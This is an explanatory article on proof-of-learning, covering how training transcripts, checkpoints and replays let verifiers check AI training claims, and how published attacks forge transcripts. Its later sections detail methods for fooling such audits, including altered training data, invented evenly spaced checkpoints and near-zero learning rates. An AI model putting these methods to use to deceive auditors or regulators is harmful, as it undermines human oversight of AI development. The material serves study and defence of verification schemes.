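# Proof-of-Learning: Verifying Claims About AI Training Runs, and How Such Proofs Are Forged

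## What would it mean to prove that a training run happened?

Proof-of-learning is a way for someone who has trained a machine-learning model to convince others that the training happened as claimed. The trainer keeps a detailed log during the run, and a checker later checks the log by re-running parts of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced the name and the first protocol in *Proof-of-Learning*. People who work on AI governance have since taken up the idea, because rules about how companies may train AI systems are of little use if nobody can check what a company did. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that at present customers and regulators mostly take a developer's word for how a model was trained. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list proof-of-learning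 among the problems to solve before outsiders can check claims about how a system was made.

### Training as a chain of small steps

A neural network is a very large formula whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers, its weights (or parameters). Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them many times over. At each step the computer takes a small portion of the training data, a batch, and measures how badly the network does on it; this measure is the loss. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

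W_i = W_{i−1} − η · ∇L(W_{i−1}, batch i)

Here W_i is the list of all weights after step i, L is the loss, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. Large runs use a more elaborate update rule, called the optimizer, which also keeps information about earlier gradients from step to step. The starting weights and the shuffling of the data into batches are random. The hardware adds a little more randomness, because rounding differences can give slightly different results when the same step is repeated. Apart from these rounding differences, anyone who knows the current weights, the batch, the settings and the random choices can compute the next weights.

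A model with a single weight shows the difficulty. Suppose each batch is one number, and the rule moves the weight halfway towards it (the formula above with L = ½(w − x)² and η = ½). Starting from 0, the batches 8 and then 6 take the weight to 4 and then to 5. In the opposite order, the same batches take it to 5.5, so the order is part of the history. But someone who sees only the final weight, 5, cannot recover that history. A run that starts from 2 and trains on 4 and then 7 also ends at 5, and the holder could also have copied the number from someone else without doing any training.

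Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), in batches that grew to about 16 million tokens. At that batch size, the run would take just under a million steps. A table in *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) gives 1.2 million, which would fit a run that began with smaller batches. Anyone who downloads the finished model gets only the weights from the last step, in a file identical to the one on Meta's own servers.

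Inventing a false training history can take no effort. Choi and colleagues give the example of a model's holder declaring that the finished weights were the random starting point. Any useful protocol therefore has to restrict which histories count, for instance by requiring evidence that the starting weights were random.

### The vocabulary of a proof

The terms below recur throughout the subject. The right-hand column applies each one to the run from 0 to 4 to 5.

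| Term | Meaning | In the one-weight run |
|---|---|---|
| Prover | The party that claims to have trained a model in a stated way | The person who claims to have reached 5 by training on 8 and then 6 |
| Verifier | The party that checks the claim | The skeptic who redoes the arithmetic |
| Checkpoint | A saved copy of the weights at one moment (with the optimizer's memory, where exact replay needs it) | The entry "after step 1: 4" |
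| Training transcript | The log a prover hands over: checkpoints, batches, settings and sources of randomness, in order | "Start 0, batch 8, weight 4, batch 6, weight 5; rule: move halfway" |
| Segment | The k training steps between two consecutive checkpoints | The step from 4 to 5, with k = 1 |
| Replay | Re-running a segment from its first checkpoint and comparing the result with the next one | Take 4, move halfway to 6, compare with the logged 5 |
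| Reproduction error | The distance between the replayed weights and the logged weights | 0.01, if the verifier's machine returns 5.01 |
| Tolerance (δ) | The largest reproduction error the verifier accepts as hardware noise | With δ = 0.02, a replay that returns 5.01 passes and one that returns 5.1 fails |

Developers save checkpoints anyway, so that they can resume training after a breakdown. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) estimates that each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes. A prover therefore saves one every k steps instead of after every step.

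A prover who writes the transcript after training can shape it to fit the finished weights. Protocols therefore use cryptographic tools that make the prover commit to the transcript early. The basic tool is the hash, a short string computed from a file of any length (256 bits in the common SHA-256 standard). Changing a single digit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and no one knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

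A commitment is a hash that the prover publishes before anyone asks for the file behind it. A prover who commits to "8, 6" on Monday cannot claim on Friday to have trained on "4, 7", because the verifier will hash the file and compare the result with the commitment. Someone who suspects "8, 6" could hash that guess and check for a match, so the prover adds a long random string to the file before hashing it. This keeps the contents private until the prover hands over the file. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their settings and data batches at the start of training, when they cannot yet know which weights the run will produce.

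If the prover published one hash of the whole dataset, it would have to reveal the whole dataset to prove that any one batch was in it. A Merkle tree avoids this. With four batches, A to D, the prover hashes each batch, then hashes A's and B's hashes together and C's and D's hashes together. It hashes those two results into a single root and publishes it. To reveal only C, the prover hands over C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. The verifier recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches the published one. The number of extra hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of batches, so a million batches require only twenty, or 640 bytes. A verifier could therefore inspect one batch from a run the size of Llama's without seeing the others.

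A commitment stops a prover from changing its record later, but it doesn't show that the record is true, because a prover can commit to a false record just as easily.

### Completeness and soundness

A protocol has completeness if honest runs pass and soundness if false claims fail. Jia and colleagues call the two goals "correctness" and "security". Since hardware noise and random sampling both play a part, the guarantees are probabilities, and the definition in Choi and colleagues amounts to this:

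Pr[verifier accepts an honest transcript] ≥ 1 − a

Pr[verifier rejects a false transcript] ≥ 1 − b

where a and b are both far below one half. Either condition is trivial alone. A verifier who accepts everything has perfect completeness, and one who rejects everything has perfect soundness. The tolerance δ sets them against each other: if it is too tight, honest provers fail because their chips round differently from the verifier's, and if it is too loose, a forger has room to work in.

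Soundness also depends on how much computation a forger can use. Jia and colleagues require only that making a spoof, a false transcript designed to pass verification, take on average at least as much computation as the training it describes. Choi and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the verifier must catch any forger who uses a feasible amount of computation, even if it exceeds what the training required. They do not claim to have met this standard, and they describe their methods as heuristics without a proof of robustness.

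A verifier could check a training run by repeating all of it, but Choi and colleagues note that a government that did this routinely would spend as much on audits as all AI developers together spend on training. A practical check must cost much less, and such a check will almost certainly miss a lie about a handful of data points. Choi and colleagues therefore aim to detect transcripts that are false about a substantial fraction of the data.

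### Counting the compute in a run

Some claims concern the size of a run, and the usual measure of size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. For transformers, the type of network behind current language models, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the approximation that most people still use:

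C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When the network processes one token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs about 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, costs about twice that. It has to work out how the loss responds to the weights and also how it responds to the network's intermediate results, and each of these takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, as the appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, explains. The total is 6N per token.

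For Llama 3.1 405B this gives

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is the figure Meta itself reports. The rule leaves out part of the attention mechanism, in which the network compares each token with earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues put that part of the forward pass at 2 × layers × context length × width. With Llama's 126 layers, 8,192-token context and width of 16,384, it comes to about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, some 4% of the 2N that the rule does count.

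Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Meta reports using 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), each running at about 400 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 67 days. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the model, which at the same rate would be 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 17% more, probably because the processors spent some of those hours stalled or restarting. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which support the compute thresholds in EU law, allow providers to count compute from the hardware or from the architecture. They accept an error of up to 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, so a 17% gap would be within the limit.

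In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, N counts only the active parameters, as in the estimates in *UberWeb* (2026). A looped model runs the same block of weights several times per token, so its training compute depends on the number of loops as well as on N. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) calculates the compute for that case, still using 2 operations forward and 4 backward per parameter. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or under about 2.6 times Llama's total.

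Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can count the parameters, N, but not the training tokens, D. A model's file is the same size whether it was trained on 5 trillion tokens or 15 trillion. The model's performance gives a rough hint of D, but for an actual number the verifier has to rely on the transcript.

### Three claims, and who would lie about them

"I trained this model" is a claim of ownership, and usually someone else makes the same claim. For example, a thief steals or downloads a company's weights and falsely claims to have trained the model. The dispute goes to court, and the court or its expert acts as the verifier. Jia and colleagues assume that the thief has the weights, the settings and even the training data, but not the randomness of the original run or the checkpoints saved along the way.

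The other intended use of proof-of-learning is outsourced training. A client splits a run among hired machines and sends each worker some batches, and each worker claims to have done the computation. A worker who skips it and returns plausible numbers saves electricity and still collects the fee. A worker may also return bad numbers because of sabotage or a hardware fault. The client is the verifier, and its task is easier than the court's because it chose the data and settings and only has to check whether the returned weights follow from them.

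The thief and the lazy worker both overstate the work they did, so it makes sense to judge a proof by how much work it takes to fake. If a convincing fake takes as much work as the training, they have little to gain from faking.

The claim "I did no more than I declared" reverses the problem. A developer makes it to show a regulator or another state that it has complied with an agreement that limits training. The possible liar is now the developer, who did train the model and wants to understate the run, for example by reporting fewer tokens or more innocent data. Shavit notes that this case is harder because the developer already has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost, perhaps twice as much, to hide a violation. A guarantee that forgery costs at least as much as training does not stop such a developer.

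Suppose the rules of the one-weight world allow only one step of training. The developer who went from 0 to 4 to 5 could log 4 as the random starting weight and hand over only the second step. Replay would succeed, because that step did happen. The developer could also train a second model on the same machines and leave it out of the transcript. So an authentic transcript establishes the minimum amount of training done, but enforcing a limit requires knowing the maximum. Shavit's proposal uses transcripts as part of a larger scheme in which inspectors also examine the chips to find out which runs used them.

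Some current proposals depend on claims of this kind. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want AI companies to regularly disclose how they divide their compute, with an independent auditor verifying the figures, and then to move compute away from research that makes models more capable. A company under this requirement would have a reason to understate how much compute that research uses. But the auditor may not need certainty to deter it. Both Shavit and Choi et al. assume a prover that will cheat only if it expects to keep looking compliant, so a substantial risk of exposure could be enough.

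## How does proof-of-learning record and check a run?

Jia and colleagues designed their protocol so that developers can train as before. The prover only has to keep a log. If someone later disputes the claim, the verifier first checks the starting weights and then chooses some segments to replay.

Besides correctness and security, the design had four goals. The first was that checking a run should take less computation than training and work even if the verifier has different hardware from the prover. The other three were that the method should suit any kind of model, add little work for the prover, and produce a short proof, ideally one whose length does not depend on the number of steps. The protocol does not meet this last goal, because the log grows with every checkpoint.

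### What goes into the log

A proof has four parts, which Jia and colleagues label W, I, H and A. Each part is a list ordered by training step.

- W holds the weights. The prover saves a checkpoint every k steps and leaves the entries in between empty.
- I holds the batch indices, which show which items of the dataset went into each batch (for example, images 17, 40,212 and so on).
- H holds the data signatures, a hash of the contents of each batch. Without them, a prover could keep the indices and later swap image 17 for a different picture.
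- A holds auxiliary information, such as the learning rate at each step, the optimizer, the loss function and the architecture.

At each step, the prover takes the next batch, updates the weights, and adds the indices, the hash and the settings to the log. Every k steps, it also adds the weights. In the code that Jia and colleagues released, a checkpoint also contains the optimizer state and the current position in the learning-rate schedule, because a replay without them would compute different updates.

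When the run is over, the prover encrypts the whole log with the verifier's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a file that only the verifier's private key can open. The prover then signs the encrypted file with its own private key, and has it timestamped or publishes it in a public ledger. The encryption stops a thief from copying the log and presenting it as his own. The signature shows whose log it is, and the date shows who had one first. The prover has to choose the verifier at this point, even if a theft might not happen for years.

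The date settles a dispute with a thief who turns up later, but it is little evidence of how the prover made the log, since publication comes only after the last training step. Shavit's suggestion that developers commit to their data and settings at the start partly solves this problem.

The verifier also needs the training data. If the dataset is public, the indices are enough to find each batch. If it is private, the prover can publish only the hashes and hand over the batches when the verifier asks for them, which Jia and colleagues call lazy verification. The released code simplifies the paper's protocol by computing one SHA-256 hash for the whole dataset and leaving out encryption and signing. This is adequate for experiments on public images, but a prover with private data would need the separate hashes.

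### Checking where the run began

Suppose a thief takes a finished model, trains it for a few more steps and keeps an honest log of them. Every segment in the log will pass a replay, and the thief can claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. The verifier therefore examines the first checkpoint before replaying anything.

Developers usually draw the starting weights of each layer from a bell curve or a uniform distribution centred on zero, with a width that depends on the layer's size. The prover must state which recipe it used from a public list, because it could otherwise invent one that matches the stolen weights. The verifier then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each layer. For every value, this test compares the share of weights below that value with the share the recipe predicts, and takes the largest gap. If the recipe puts 50% of the weights below zero and the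 layer has 54% there, the gap is at least four percentage points. The p-value is the probability that a genuine random draw from the recipe would produce a gap at least this large. A four-point gap is common in a layer of 100 weights but would almost never happen by chance in a layer of 10,000. The verifier rejects the proof if the p-value for any layer is below 0.01.

Jia and colleagues tried the test on two image classifiers. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. At least one layer of ResNet-20 failed the test after 7 training steps on average, when the network classified 10.5% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. ResNet-50 failed after a single step, with an accuracy of 1.1%, compared with 1% for guessing. A model that has learned anything useful is therefore very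 unlikely to pass as untrained unless someone has deliberately altered its weights to pass the test.

The threshold should account for the number of layers, however. If each of 20 layers has a 1% chance of failing by bad luck, an honest prover fails about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). Jia and colleagues recommend a correction for repeated testing only when the layers are not initialized independently, but the risk of a false failure also grows with the number of independent layers. A verifier could divide the threshold by the number of layers. This should delay detection only slightly, because the lowest p-value in the experiments dropped almost to zero within a few steps.

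Many honest models also fail the test, because they start from already trained weights. Jia and colleagues propose a chain of trust, in which the prover attaches an earlier proof for the starting weights. That proof may rest on another, and so on back to a random start. A verifier that has already checked the earlier proof only has to look it up. Otherwise it must check every link, and the chances of passing multiply. If an honest proof passes 95% of the time, an honest chain of five passes only 77% of the time. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this limits long chains. The chain also depends on other developers' cooperation. A company that builds on Llama 3.1, for example, can't complete its chain unless Meta has produced a proof for the original model.

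Outsourced training avoids the problem because the client chooses the starting point. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for further training existing models on hired machines. The client publishes the starting checkpoint as part of the task, so the verifier doesn't need to test it.

### Choosing and replaying segments

The verifier measures how far the weights moved between each pair of consecutive checkpoints, then replays the Q segments with the largest movements in each epoch (one full pass through the training data). In the one-weight run that went from 0 to 4 to 5, the movements are 4 and 1, so a verifier with Q = 1 would replay the first step.

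The verifier checks the largest steps because a forger who takes a shortcut tends to leave a jump in the weights. Honest training mostly proceeds in small steps, since a large one is likely to overshoot. Jia and colleagues tested a spliced log. They briefly trained a new network from a proper random start, then attached the log of one more epoch of training on a stolen model. Every step was genuine except the one joining the two parts, where the weights moved about as far as the distance between two unrelated models, much further than in any honest step. With Q = 1 and k = 1, the verifier finds this jump. If it had checked the same number of steps at random, one per epoch on average, its chance of finding the jump would have been 1 in 390.

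Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) report in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, a plain-language account of the protocol, that checking one or two segments per epoch was enough to expose the forgeries they had tried. But a forger who knows the rule for choosing segments can plan around it, and some later protocols choose segments at random. One is *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), designed for checking training runs in scientific research.

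Before replaying a segment, the verifier checks the segment's data against the logged hashes. It then carries out the k updates and rejects the whole proof if even one reproduction error exceeds δ. The verifier can check the updates between steps 40,000 and 40,039 without knowing how the prover reached step 40,000.

An honest prover has to pass every check. With 200 epochs and Q = 1, there are 200 replays. If each passes with a probability of 99.9% and failures are independent, the prover passes all of them only 82% of the time. The tolerance therefore has to be larger than the largest error that honest hardware is likely to produce, not just the average error.

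### How far an honest replay drifts

If computers were perfectly repeatable, δ could be zero. To describe what happens in practice, Jia and colleagues add a noise term to the formula for a training step:

W_{t+1} = W_t − η · ∇L(W_t, batch t) + z_t

Here z_t is the small random error from the hardware and its basic software at step t. They assume that the errors at different steps are independent and follow the same distribution, and prove that the entropy of the run, a measure of how unpredictable its path is, then grows in proportion to the number of steps. For example, if the noise at each step could take two equally likely values, there would be 2 possible paths after one step, 1,024 after ten and 2^78,000 after 78,000.

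Jia and colleagues consider this noise useful because a thief who has the finished weights can't guess the path that led to them. This is part of their argument that forging a proof takes at least as much work as training. But the noise also prevents a verifier from checking a run by repeating it from the beginning and comparing the final weights.

The theorem covers the number of possible paths but not how far apart they end up. To measure that distance, Jia and colleagues trained both networks for 200 epochs, then repeated the training with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order. Each dataset has 50,000 training images, so with 128 images per batch, an epoch took 390 steps and each run took 78,000 steps.

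They measured the error in several ways. The most familiar is the l2 distance, the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. To give the result a scale, they divided it by a reference distance, d_ref, which is the average distance between two models trained with the same architecture, dataset and initialization recipe but different random starts and batch orders. An error of 1 means the replay ended as far from the original as an independently trained model would on average.

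| | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Error when replaying single steps | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Error when replaying the whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| Error for the whole run with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |
| d_ref (l2 distance) | 71.4 | 58.2 |

A single training step is almost perfectly repeatable. But repeating the whole ResNet-20 run, with everything the same except the noise, produced a model nearly as far from the original as an unrelated model. Each replay in the protocol starts from a logged checkpoint, so noise can build up only over the k steps of one segment.

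The deterministic operations in the third row are settings in PyTorch, a common software library for training, that make some calculations give the same result each time. They reduced the error for ResNet-20 by about 40% but didn't reduce it for ResNet-50, where Jia and colleagues suspect that most of the noise came from a source the settings don't control. They also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Saving checkpoints frequently worked better. Even with only one checkpoint per epoch (k = 390), the ResNet-20 error was lower than with deterministic operations over the whole run, with no loss of speed or accuracy.

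### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance has to lie between two distances:

largest honest reproduction error < δ < d_ref

Above the upper limit, the verifier would accept a replay that ended as far from the log as an unrelated model. For ResNet-20 with k = 1, the upper limit is 71.4 and the lower limit is a thousandth of that, about 0.07. Longer segments raise the lower limit and narrow the range. The right δ also depends on the hardware, architecture, dataset and learning rate, so the verifier has to calibrate it for each case. Jia and colleagues add that the law could prescribe acceptable ranges for δ and a value for Q.

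The published guidance offers more than one way to choose δ within the range. The paper suggests using the average size of a few training updates. When k = 1 this seems generous, because the tolerance is then as large as the movement the verifier is checking. The plain-language account puts δ at about a hundredth of d_ref, or 0.7 for ResNet-20. The released code defaults to 10 for the l2 distance, about a seventh of d_ref. The same code is much stricter when it measures the angle between the two sets of weights. These values differ by more than a factor of ten, which matters because a forger can use any discrepancy smaller than δ.

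Calibration can also be expensive, because measuring d_ref requires training at least two models from start to finish. This is easy with CIFAR-10, but it would defeat the purpose of a cheap check if the model had cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

Later protocols calibrate the boundary on honest replays instead. Su and colleagues run the declared training for a short time on several types of GPU and record how much the gradients differ. They compare gradients because some parts of the update rule can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. With the boundary set this way, honest training with the same configuration exceeded it less than 0.5% of the time.

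In SciCheck, the verifier trains its own model, replays segments of that run, and sets δ at ten times the largest error it sees. It measures each error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. If a prover skips a segment and logs unchanged weights, the error for that segment is therefore 1.

For one of the three types of network that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the tolerance δ ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's run. In one case the forger had computed only the first 35 of a segment's 50 steps. The error was 0.58 and δ happened to be 0.65, so the segment passed. The networks had at most 500,000 parameters, so it is unclear whether δ would vary as much for large models.

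### What the log and the check cost

For a run of E epochs with S steps each, the prover saves E × S / k checkpoints and the verifier replays E × Q × k steps, which is a fraction Q × k / S of the run.

The ResNet-20 run with k = 39 and Q = 1 has 78,000 / 39 = 2,000 checkpoints, or ten per epoch. The network has about 270,000 parameters of four bytes each, so a checkpoint takes up 1.08 MB and the log takes up about 2.2 GB. The verifier replays one 39-step segment in each of the 200 epochs, for a total of 7,800 steps, or a tenth of the run.

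| k | Q | Checkpoints | Storage (weights only) | Share of the run replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 0.26% |
| 39 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 10% |
| 100 | 2 | 780 | 0.84 GB | 51% |
| 390 | 1 | 200 | 0.22 GB | 100% |

For a given Q, halving the storage doubles the amount of training the verifier must replay. Jia and colleagues point out that a prover can use the checkpoints that developers commonly save once per epoch, without using extra storage. But as the last row shows, each epoch then contains only one segment, so a verifier who replays the largest segment of every epoch replays the entire run. The released code uses k = 100 and Q = 2 by default. It may replay more than the 51% shown, because it selects the largest movements separately for each of four distance measures and replays all the segments it finds.

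Saving each weight in two bytes instead of four halves the storage, and Jia and colleagues found that this added very little error. Also saving the optimizer's memory, as their code does, roughly doubles the storage, because the optimizer for these networks keeps one extra number per weight.

Jia and colleagues also considered keeping only hashes of the checkpoints, which would take up almost no space. But a replay never reproduces the weights exactly, so the hashes would not match even for an honest run, and the verifier could not tell whether the two sets of weights were close. Some hashes give similar results for similar inputs, but Jia and colleagues expected it to be hard to find a setting that works for every choice of E, Q and k, and left this to future work.

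With private data there is another cost, which is disclosure. Jia and colleagues calculate the share of the dataset that the verifier can expect to see as

1 − (1 − Q × k / S)^E

With k = 39, Q = 1 and 200 epochs, the probability that the verifier sees a given image is 1 − 0.9²⁰⁰, which is practically 1. The verifier replays only a tenth of the run, but each epoch uses the whole dataset in a new order, so after 200 epochs the verifier has almost certainly seen every image. In a run that goes through its data only once, the verifier would see a tenth of the data. Jia and colleagues mention that prover and verifier could use cryptographic methods to compute on the data without revealing it, but this would take more computation.

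### From ResNet to large language models

A large language model has over a million times as many parameters as ResNet-20, and each parameter takes up more space in a checkpoint. Adam, the usual optimizer for these models, keeps two running averages for every weight. According to *TierCheck* (2026), these averages and a precise copy of the weights take up 12 bytes per parameter, out of 14 for a full checkpoint. The prover must also save the optimizer's data, because training cannot restart properly without it (*DataStates-LLM*, 2026). *BitSnap* (2025) puts one checkpoint of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at 2.3 terabytes and estimates that a fast solid-state drive would need about 11 minutes to write it.

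For Llama 3.1 405B, each checkpoint would take up 5.7 terabytes at 14 bytes per parameter. If the prover saved 2,000 checkpoints, as in the ResNet example, the log would take up about 11 petabytes, five million times the 2.2 GB above. Training took about 1.2 million steps, so each segment would cover about 600. Replaying a tenth of the run would take 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or almost a week on the 16,384 GPUs that Meta used.

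The rule for choosing segments is also awkward to apply to language models, which typically see most of their training data only once or a few times. "The Q largest updates per epoch" might mean a single segment in the whole run, so the verifier would have to divide the run into artificial epochs. To find the largest updates, it also has to compare all the checkpoints, including those it will never replay. Even if it needed only the weights, at two bytes each, the prover would have to send it 1.6 petabytes.

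Random selection makes it easier to reduce storage, because the verifier can choose segments without looking at the weights. In SciCheck, the prover commits to each epoch's checkpoints with a single Merkle root, learns which segments the verifier has drawn, and deletes the rest. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 for the small networks that Nguyen and colleagues tested, though they warn that a prover who sees the draws during the run can learn when the checking is over. A prover who kept a tenth of the Llama checkpoints would still need more than a petabyte of storage.

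The other way to save space is to make the segments longer. Su and colleagues widened the interval between checkpoints from 1 step to 2,000 while training a Qwen3 language model. This reduced storage almost 2,000-fold, and their check still caught every attack they tried. The whole scheme added 14.3% to the computation. Their setting is also more favourable than Llama's original training run, because a client adapting an existing model often trains only a small set of added weights, and the checkpoints then need to contain only those weights and their optimizer state.

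## Can a training transcript be forged for less than the cost of training?

Transcripts in the protocol that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 can be forged with less computation than training takes. Someone who has stolen a model's weights can write a transcript that passes every replay without computing any gradients. Changing the tolerance stops the forgeries that need the least computation, but no one has proved that it stops all of them, or that a forger can't find a sequence of genuine training steps that reaches the stolen weights with little computation.

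### The security argument of 2021

Jia and colleagues distinguished four kinds of spoof. The examples in the table refer to the one-weight run, in which an honest prover starts at 0, trains on 8 and then 6, and ends at 5.

| Kind of spoof | What the forger hands over | In the one-weight run |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining-based | An exact reconstruction of the prover's own transcript | 0, 4, 5 with batches 8 and 6 |
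| Stochastic | A different transcript that ends at the same weights and is valid at every step | 2, 3, 5 with batches 4 and 7 |
| Structurally correct | A transcript that passes although at least one step is invalid | 0, 1, 5 with batches 2 and 3, if the verifier replays only the first step |
| Distillation-based | A valid transcript for a slightly different model that performs as well | A valid run that ends at 5.1 |

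They argue that a thief can't guess the exact path the prover's training run took, because hardware noise makes the number of possible paths grow exponentially with the length of the run.

The thief could instead work backwards from the final weights and look for any path that leads to them. This means finding, for each W_t, some earlier weights W_{t−1} that satisfy

W_{t−1} − η · ∇L(W_{t−1}) = W_t

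Reversing a training step is easy in the one-weight example. If the last batch was 6 and the final weight is 5, the weight before it was 2 × 5 − 6 = 4. In a neural network, the gradient depends in a complicated way on the unknown W_{t−1}, so no formula gives W_{t−1} directly. The thief has to guess it, compute the gradient at the guess, and correct the guess. Each guess takes at least one gradient computation, which is the main computation in a training step, so reversing a whole run should take at least as much computation as training.

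A thief might save work by taking fewer and larger backward steps. Jia and colleagues tried this on LeNet-5, a small network for recognizing digits, and the reproduction error rose quickly once the learning rate exceeded 0.0001. When they reversed ResNet-20 by 50 steps, the reproduction error was 0.048 of the distance between unrelated models, compared with 0.001 for honest single steps. The backward path didn't end at a plausible starting point either. After they reversed a model that had trained for exactly 50 steps, some layers failed the test for random weights, with p-values as low as 10⁻²⁸.

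"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" conjectures, without a known way to prove it, that reversing training by numerical root-finding takes at least as much computation as training. The conjecture doesn't cover other methods of forgery. A forger can submit any list of checkpoints that keeps the error below δ in the segments the verifier replays. The huge number of possible paths only makes it hard to guess a particular one, and the forger can use any path that passes.

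To address forgeries built forwards, Jia and colleagues tested particular examples, such as the spliced log, and relied on the fact that the log includes the loss function. A forger could reach the stolen weights quickly by adding a term to the loss that pulls the network towards them. But the log would then list the stolen weights among the settings, which would expose the forgery.

### Altered data and invented checkpoints

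Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) published the first attack in the same year, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. An adversarial example is an image altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to alter training images until training on them produced a desired change in the weights. The attack was within the rules of the 2021 protocol, which allowed for a forger who modifies the training data.

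In Zhang and colleagues' simplest attack, which they call a strawman, the forger trains a new network honestly for a short time, then alters one batch so that a single step lands on the stolen weights. In the one-weight world, a forger at 1 who wants to reach 5 logs a batch of 9. In a network, the forger repeatedly adjusts the images to reduce the remaining distance to the stolen weights while keeping the alterations small. The attack worked poorly on CIFAR-10, where the forgery took almost as long as honest training (4,591 seconds against 4,607) and its reproduction error was 0.28, more than eight times the honest proof's 0.033.

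Their more serious attack invents all the checkpoints. The forger draws random values from the declared recipe, then puts the largest where the stolen model has its largest weight, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on. The test for random weights checks only the values in a layer, not their positions, so this starting point passes even though it is much closer to the stolen weights than an ordinary random start. The forger then spaces the other checkpoints evenly between this start and the stolen weights, so that neighboring checkpoints are less than δ apart.

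The data now only have to leave the weights almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues altered each batch until its gradient nearly vanished, which on CIFAR-10 reduced the gradient's squared length from 61 to 0.12. A replay of such a segment ends close to where it began, and since the next logged checkpoint is less than δ away, the segment passes. The altered images look the same as the originals. The attack also works with images that the honest prover never used, so the verifier can't expose it by comparing the two datasets.

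A forged step takes more computation than an honest one. Zhang and colleagues count 31 gradient computations per forged step, one for the update and three for each of ten rounds of alteration. If the honest run had 78,000 steps, forgery therefore saves computation only when the transcript has fewer than 78,000 / 31 ≈ 2,516. If the transcript is too short, though, its checkpoints are too far apart to pass. In their measurements on CIFAR-10, transcripts of 1,000 to 4,000 steps both passed and took less time than training. On CIFAR-100 the range was only 1,300 to 1,700. A faster version, which alters all the batches of a segment together, widened these ranges to 1,000–6,000 and 1,500–4,000. A verifier could reject such short transcripts, but this would not always work. On a ten-class sample of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the faster version still took less time than training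 with a transcript of 18,000 steps, close to the honest run's 20,200.

### The designers' reply

Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several of the protocol's designers, answered in a blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, and at more length in a 2022 paper, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

They tried to reproduce the single jump to the stolen weights but could not get it to converge. They argue that altering an image can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible updates, because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, while an update to ResNet-20 has 270,000 components that can take almost any value. But a batch of 128 images contains 393,216 numbers, more than the network has weights, so counting alone doesn't rule out the attack on ResNet-20. Better evidence against the attack is that neither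 team could make it work.

The attack with closely spaced checkpoints worked only with a loose tolerance. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had used segments of 100 steps and a tolerance δ of a tenth of the distance between unrelated models. When Fang and colleagues used segments of 10 steps and a correspondingly smaller δ, the alterations no longer converged. Training software adds small constants to some calculations to keep them stable, and these prevent the gradient from vanishing completely. Fang and colleagues consider the attack easy to prevent, since the verifier should set the segment length. In their blog post, they add that the honest errors in the attack paper were about ten times smaller than their own, and they suspect that the forger and the verifier had used the same machine.

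The complaint about segment length is only partly fair. The designers' code also uses k = 100 by default, and k = 10 would make the log ten times as large. In any case, Fang and colleagues agree that the protocol is insecure, and their own attacks work at any segment length.

### Forging a transcript without training

Their simplest attack, the infinitesimal update attack, works with any logged data, so the forger doesn't need to alter it. The forger draws genuinely random initial weights, places checkpoints along a straight line from them to the stolen weights, and declares a learning rate close to zero.

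In the one-weight example with δ = 0.02, the forger would log the weights 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 5. When the verifier replays the step from 4.00, the tiny learning rate leaves the weight at practically 4.00. The logged value is 4.01, so the error is 0.01, which is less than δ, and the step passes. All 500 steps pass the same way.

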